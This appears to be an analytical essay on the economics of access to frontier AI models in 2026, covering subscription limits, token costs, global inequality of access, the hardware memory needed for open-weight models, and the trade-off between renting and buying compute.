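| Claude Max | $100 | Five times Pro's allowance, up to half of it for Fable |

Claude's Ultra plan doubles Max's weekly allowance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that Fable uses up an allowance faster than other Claude models do. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that running GPT-6 Astra at Ultrafast speed uses up the included allowance at eight times the standard rate, so a $500 subscriber who always uses it gets an eighth as much work done before the allowance runs out.

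Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by the token. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the plan to a shortage of computing power and thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made it untenable. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. In July, Anthropic announced that Max subscribers would keep Fable.

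Customers on the $20 plan did worse. They got a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices for Fable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. At the time, $100 bought two million tokens of Fable's output, which an agent can use in a day or two. Competition protected the subscribers who paid most, but by September customers on the $20 plan could get Astra from OpenAI for the same price.

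### A day's work at OpenAI

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If all of it went on output from GPT-6.2 Astra at the December price, it would buy

$2,400 ÷ $40 per million tokens = 60 million tokens a day

and over a working year it would come to

$2,400 × 250 days = $600,000.

Agents read far more than they write. Suppose that for every token an agent writes, it reads two new ones and rereads 50 from a cache, where the host stores text the model has already processed. Adding new tokens to the cache costs $10 per million, and rereading cached ones costs $0.40 per million. Each million tokens of output then costs $40 for the output itself, $20 for the new tokens and $20 for the cached ones, or $80 in total. At that rate, $2,400 pays for 30 million tokens of output.

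A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. The researcher gets through that much in 48 minutes of an eight-hour day.

The gap in use is smaller than the gap in money, because subscribers get tokens that would cost more than their subscriptions at list prices. Forkast quotes Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day of trying Fable 5 on a $100-a-month plan. If he could have kept that up every day, the OpenAI researcher would still have used about 22 times as much. A customer would have paid $2,400 for the researcher's usage. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, although it can't sell the same computing power to anyone else.

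The researcher's figure is also rising quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that it was just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it quadrupled in about two months. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

A start-up with ten engineers would need $6 million a year at list prices to match October's level. It can buy the same public model as a much richer competitor but may not be able to afford nearly as much use of it.

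### Who pays, and where

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. That is between 5 and 6 percent. The share with access to the strongest model is probably lower, since some subscribers will have chosen the $8 Go plan, which comes with a small model.

Many people who don't use the strongest models may not want them. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, but mostly to look up basic information. A small model does this well enough, and people who have never seen an AI agent write a program have little reason to pay for a stronger one.

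Use of AI varies with income and country. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with about 14 percent in the Global South. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries, so the gap in basic use may narrow. It also found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Neither study separates use of the strongest models from use of the free ones, and the gap between countries is probably wider for the strongest models.

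A $20 monthly subscription costs 0.4 percent of the income of somebody who earns $5,000 a month and 10 percent for somebody who earns $200. OpenAI lowers the price of Go in some countries, but Go does not include Astra.

In *AI inequality*, the newsletter writer adlrocha expects three classes of user to form: researchers inside the leading companies, people who can afford high token prices or their own hardware, and everyone else. A computer that can run decent models at home starts at about $2,000, which adlrocha considers affordable for a software engineer in London but not for a researcher in Lagos or Bogotá. This division describes heavy use well but exaggerates the barrier to occasional use, because a researcher in Lagos who needs Fable for one hard problem can buy a few dollars' worth of tokens.

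Developers also offer some groups free or discounted access. OpenAI is offering 100,000 academic researchers its most advanced ChatGPT models for free, and Anthropic sells its team plans to eligible nonprofits at a discount. These offers help people with little money only if they belong to a group the company has chosen.

### The memory a downloaded model needs

People who download weights pay nothing for tokens, but they need a computer with enough memory to hold the file. The calculation is simple:

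memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Developers usually train with more bits, so this figure assumes some rounding. The last column of the table gives the number of cards needed to hold the weights, using Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits | Gaming cards |
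|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 or Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the machine.

Kimi uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but it picks different ones each time, so the computer needs access to all of them. At four bits per parameter, those 104 billion fill 52 gigabytes, which the computer has to read again for every token. An ordinary desktop computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second from its main memory could produce at most two tokens a second, even if the whole model fit in that memory. The computer could instead read the weights from a fast disk at 10 gigabytes a second,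 but a 1,000-token answer might then take almost an hour and a half.

Forty-four gaming cards at $2,500 each would cost $110,000, and no normal computer has room for them. Companies instead use servers with eight data-centre chips. The larger servers have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is enough for Kimi and its working memory, and cost several hundred thousand dollars.

Lower cost estimates usually assume a smaller model or more heavily rounded weights. In *The Inference Shift*, medallurgy estimates that a machine able to run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 costs $5,600, the price of an Apple Mac Studio, and imagines a graduate student in Nairobi doing computational chemistry on her own device. But the model needs 336 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, and in 2025 about $5,600 bought a Mac Studio with 256. She would have to round the weights further, and the model she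 ran would date from December 2024.

Memory also became scarce in 2026. Supply agreements and advance orders for AI take about half of the available capacity, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC (reported by Android Authority in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects sales of personal computers to fall by about 14 percent in 2026 and again in 2027. Demand for memory from the data centres that run hosted models is therefore making it harder to run a model at home.

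The shortage may do more harm to people who would never download weights. For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to use even a free chatbot, and IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

### Buying a machine or renting one

For one person, renting an open-weight model from a host is nearly always cheaper than buying a machine to run it. Forkast put Fable 5's price at 70 times DeepSeek's. If that ratio holds for output tokens, DeepSeek charged about 70 cents per million.

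Suppose a host charges the same price for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a buyer can get a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for $10,000. The model uses 16 billion parameters per token, which take up 8 gigabytes at four bits each. If the computer reads 800 gigabytes a second from memory, it can generate at most 100 tokens a second, or 8.6 million a day. The host would sell those tokens for about $6. Ignoring electricity, the buyer would recover the $10,000 after four and a half years of running the computer day and night, or after more than a century of running it an hour a day.

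A host can charge so little because each time it reads the weights, it uses them to continue many customers' answers at once, whereas a machine at home does the same reading for one person.

An organisation that wants to run Kimi privately can also rent chips instead of the finished service. At $4 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips costs $768 a day, less than a third of what the median OpenAI researcher uses. A company could rent the server just for the length of one confidential project.

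People who buy their own machines mostly do so for privacy or control. OpenAI now gives new customers less control, because it has closed its fine-tuning service to them. A hospital that wants to train a model on its own records therefore has a stronger reason to start from published weights.

### How far behind a home computer is

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

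The lag has probably grown since, at least for difficult work. At four bits per parameter, the card can hold at most 64 billion parameters, with no room left for working memory, while the best open-weight models have grown to trillions. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits comfortably, scored 20 in Artificial Analysis's November comparison, and Kimi scored 46.

AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Ahmad Osman, who predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one of these cards by late 2027. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. In Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If Osman is right, a home computer will then match the best closed models from about 22 months earlier. He calls his forecast conservative, so it could happen sooner.

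One to two years is a reasonable estimate for demanding work in December 2026. Epoch's 6 to 12 months may still be about right for short questions like those in popular tests.

### A better model or more of the same one

For an individual, the first $20 a month buys a better model, and spending more mostly buys more use and speed. The main exception is Claude, where a $20 subscriber has to pay extra for any use of Fable. Models stronger than the public versions require the developer's approval as well as money. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2 but sells Mythos only to customers it has vetted. GPT-6 Cyber costs two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra and also requires OpenAI's approval.

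More use can produce better results, though. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Paying for several answers to the same question is worthwhile when the answers are easy to check, as with a program that either passes its tests or fails them. It is much less useful for legal advice, where picking the right answer out of ten may take as much skill as writing it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand other agents over several days, but few customers could afford to test that. Most of the test scores Anthropic publishes for the model come from its highest effort setting, so subscribers who use lower settings to save tokens may never see it perform that well.

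Running more agents for longer doesn't always make up for a weaker model. The programmer Victor Taelin, whose work adlrocha describes, ran 32 GPT-5 agents for 20 hours each to make a programming language run faster, then gave Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 another eight hours. The best result was a gain of 6 to 34 percent. In two hours, Fable 5 made one test run about 19 times as fast and more than doubled the speed of four others, although the average gain was only 22 percent. On the problems where Fable found something the older models had missed, a few dollars of its use achieved more than hundreds of hours of GPT-5.
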